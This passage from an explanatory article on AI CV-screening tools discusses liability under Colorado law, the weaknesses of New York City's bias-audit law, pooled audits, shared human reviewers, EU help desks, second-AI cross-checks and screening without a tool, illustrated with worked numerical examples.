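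- Can I see the text that the model received from each CV?

"We take fairness seriously" doesn't answer any of these.

Legal liability gives providers another reason to test. Under Colorado's new law, as Mondaq summarises it, courts divide responsibility for unlawful discrimination between the developer and the deployer by relative fault. The law also voids contract terms that protect a company from liability for its own discriminatory acts, which helps small firms that can't negotiate their contracts. But the developer isn't liable for uses it neither intended nor agreed to, so if an office manager screens bookkeepers with a tool meant for screening sales staff, her firm may bear the liability alone.

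A federal judge has ruled in a lawsuit against Workday, a large HR software provider, that the company can count as an employer under anti-discrimination law because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that the ruling doesn't relieve the customers of liability. Sarah Bana, an economist Dunham interviewed, said the legal exposure "sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor", though it probably depends on the vendor.

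### New York City's audits

An independent auditor can test a tool without relying on the provider's claims about it. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen people with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The law sets no minimum size for employers. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

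The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. No ratio counts as a failure, so an employer can publish a very poor result and still comply. The audit doesn't cover age, disability or where someone trained, so it would miss the deduction for foreign diplomas unless that deduction affected one racial group more than the others.

The city's rules do address the lack of data at small firms. An employer may rely on an audit that combines the records of several employers, as long as it contributes its own records or hasn't used the tool before. If there are too few real cases for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. In one of the city's examples, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor records from several customers.

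Pooling makes audits much cheaper for each firm. If an audit cost $20,000, a firm with two vacancies a year would pay $10,000 per vacancy, while 500 customers sharing the audit would pay $40 each. Pooling also solves the problem of having too few applicants, since seven firms with 60 applicants each for a bookkeeping job would together have about 200 men and 200 women.

But combining results for different jobs can hide a bias. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers apply for bookkeeping jobs. The tool advances 20% of the men for both kinds of job, but 30% of the women for warehouse jobs and 10% for bookkeeping. Overall, it advances 200 men and 200 women, so the impact ratio is 1, even though the ratio for bookkeeping jobs alone is 0.5.

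Something like this happens with real applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the algorithm disadvantaged their group by the standards of American discrimination law. Dunham reports that the bias did not show in the overall averages.

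The study also found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions were recommended for rejection for all ten, more than chance would explain. When many employers use the same vendor, an office manager who reads a rejected CV may be the first person to do so.

### What studies of the New York law found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Most of the employers came from a list of employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, and others were leading internship providers, so few were probably small firms.

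The missing reports don't prove that employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC's AI Bias Audit Law*, says employers can avoid New York City's AI bias audit law by having human managers play the predominant role in decisions. If the office manager reads every CV and gives the tool's score less weight than her own opinion, nobody has to audit the tool. The law therefore lets a firm replace an audit with reviewing individual cases, which can't find the same faults.

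The audits that employers do publish vary a lot in quality. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find from the law's first 16 months for *Auditing the Audits*. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. This matters because employers set different cut-offs, so the same tool may be fair at one employer but unfair at another. About 16% of the reports used test data, some of which had little to do with real hiring. In one case, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores.

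Gerchick and colleagues found that about 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* found only nine such ratios among 386, but an audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count towards the 53%. Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, because these could help an applicant sue them. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

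Missing data can also change the result. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50% of men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, but the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 were women and the tool advanced them, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest possible ratios for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

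The city did little to enforce the law at first. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. The city had received two complaints in two years. The comptroller explained in an announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that applicants often don't know an employer has used AI on them, so they have no reason to complain.

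Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the responsible agency has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities.

The city only requires employers to publish the audit, so any duty to act on a bad one comes from discrimination law. But Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that the Trump administration is attacking the rule against hiring practices that disadvantage a group without good reason. Burrows used to chair the federal agency that enforces the rule.

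### A reviewer shared between firms

Small firms could also share an expert. European data protection law already lets a company appoint an outside data protection officer, who may work for many clients. Germany's savings banks share a company that uses their combined data to build and check credit rating models. These banks are much larger than a 30-person company, but they show that firms can pool both their records and the experts who analyse them.

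For hiring, a trade association could employ an experienced recruiter to reread 20 randomly chosen rejections from each vacancy. At three minutes per CV, that takes an hour per vacancy, so 40 firms with two vacancies a year would need 80 hours, or two weeks' work. If one rejection in eight is wrong, the recruiter would see about 200 wrongful rejections a year, enough to notice that the tool often loses second pages or misreads careers at sea. The office manager, rereading 20 rejections from one vacancy, would find two or three and might think they were unrelated.

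The shared reviewer should read the CVs before seeing any verdict, because a second person working alongside the first may add little, as in Skitka's flight simulator study. The firms would also need a contract that protects applicants' data, and some would hesitate to show their applicants to an association that includes their competitors. The office manager would know more than the reviewer about what her company needs, so she wouldn't always be wrong when they disagreed.

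### Regulators' sandboxes and help desks

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new system under a regulator's supervision. The AI Act requires every EU country to have access to one, and small companies can generally take part for free. But sandboxes are mainly for companies that develop AI, so a firm that rents a finished CV-screening tool would benefit only if its provider had taken part and fixed the problems found there.

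Help desks are more useful to deployers. The European Commission runs one that answers questions about the Act, also for free. Spain's AI supervisory agency published 16 practical guides in December 2025. Sharma recommends them to teams with few resources but notes that they aren't binding. An office manager could use these resources to find out whether her tool counts as high-risk or what records to keep. Help desk staff can't tell her whether an applicant deserved a score of 61, because they have neither the tool nor the CV.

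A regulator can do more for small firms by inspecting providers, as the ICO did, because correcting one tool helps everyone who uses it. The regulator can also demand documents that a customer with a monthly subscription would never get.

### A second AI system as checker

The office manager could run all 200 CVs through a different AI system and read the ones on which the two systems disagree. This would probably cost only a few dollars. How well it works depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes.

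Suppose two tools are each wrong about 20 of 200 applicants. If their errors are unrelated, they will share about two and disagree about 36 applicants. Reading those 36 CVs takes less than two hours and covers 18 of the first tool's 20 errors. If the tools share 12 errors, they will disagree about only 16 applicants, and reading those CVs covers just 8 of the first tool's errors. The tools then agree on 92% of applicants instead of 82%, which an owner might find reassuring even though the check is much worse.

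Both products are likely to make the same errors if they use the same underlying model or learned from similar text. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* cites research showing that CV screening with language models reproduces many of the gender and racial disparities of older hiring algorithms. A second system might therefore also mark down the woman who trained in Turkey. It would repeat the mistake about the man from the restaurant if it received the same text with the second page missing, so it should work from the original file.

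With a second AI system, the office manager still has to decide which one is right, and she may find it harder to overrule two systems that agree than one. In Colorado, she also couldn't use the second system for the human review that a rejected applicant can request.

### Sorting without rejecting, or doing without

A firm can also avoid the problem by never letting the tool reject anyone. If the tool only sorts the CVs and the office manager reads all 200, every applicant gets a human reading, but she saves no time. If she stops after the first 100, the tool has in effect rejected the other 100. New York's rules treat a ranking much like a recommendation, so calling the tool a sorting aid doesn't by itself exempt it from the law.

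The firm can instead do without the tool. *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it used such systems elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. A company of 30 people could put three questions in its advertisement: whose accounts have you kept, for how long, and have you prepared tax returns? Reading 200 short answers at 30 seconds each takes an hour and 40 minutes, and reading the 60 most promising CVs takes another three hours. The total of four hours and 40 minutes is over an hour less than the mixed version of the screen that asks for her judgment first.

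The man from the restaurant could mention his six years of accounts, and the purser could explain that she paid a crew of 60. The woman who trained in Turkey would lose points for her diploma only if the office manager held it against her. Some applicants would exaggerate, and the office manager might choose less well than a good tool. But the owner could check her choices by reading the same answers and CVs, without knowing anything about AI.
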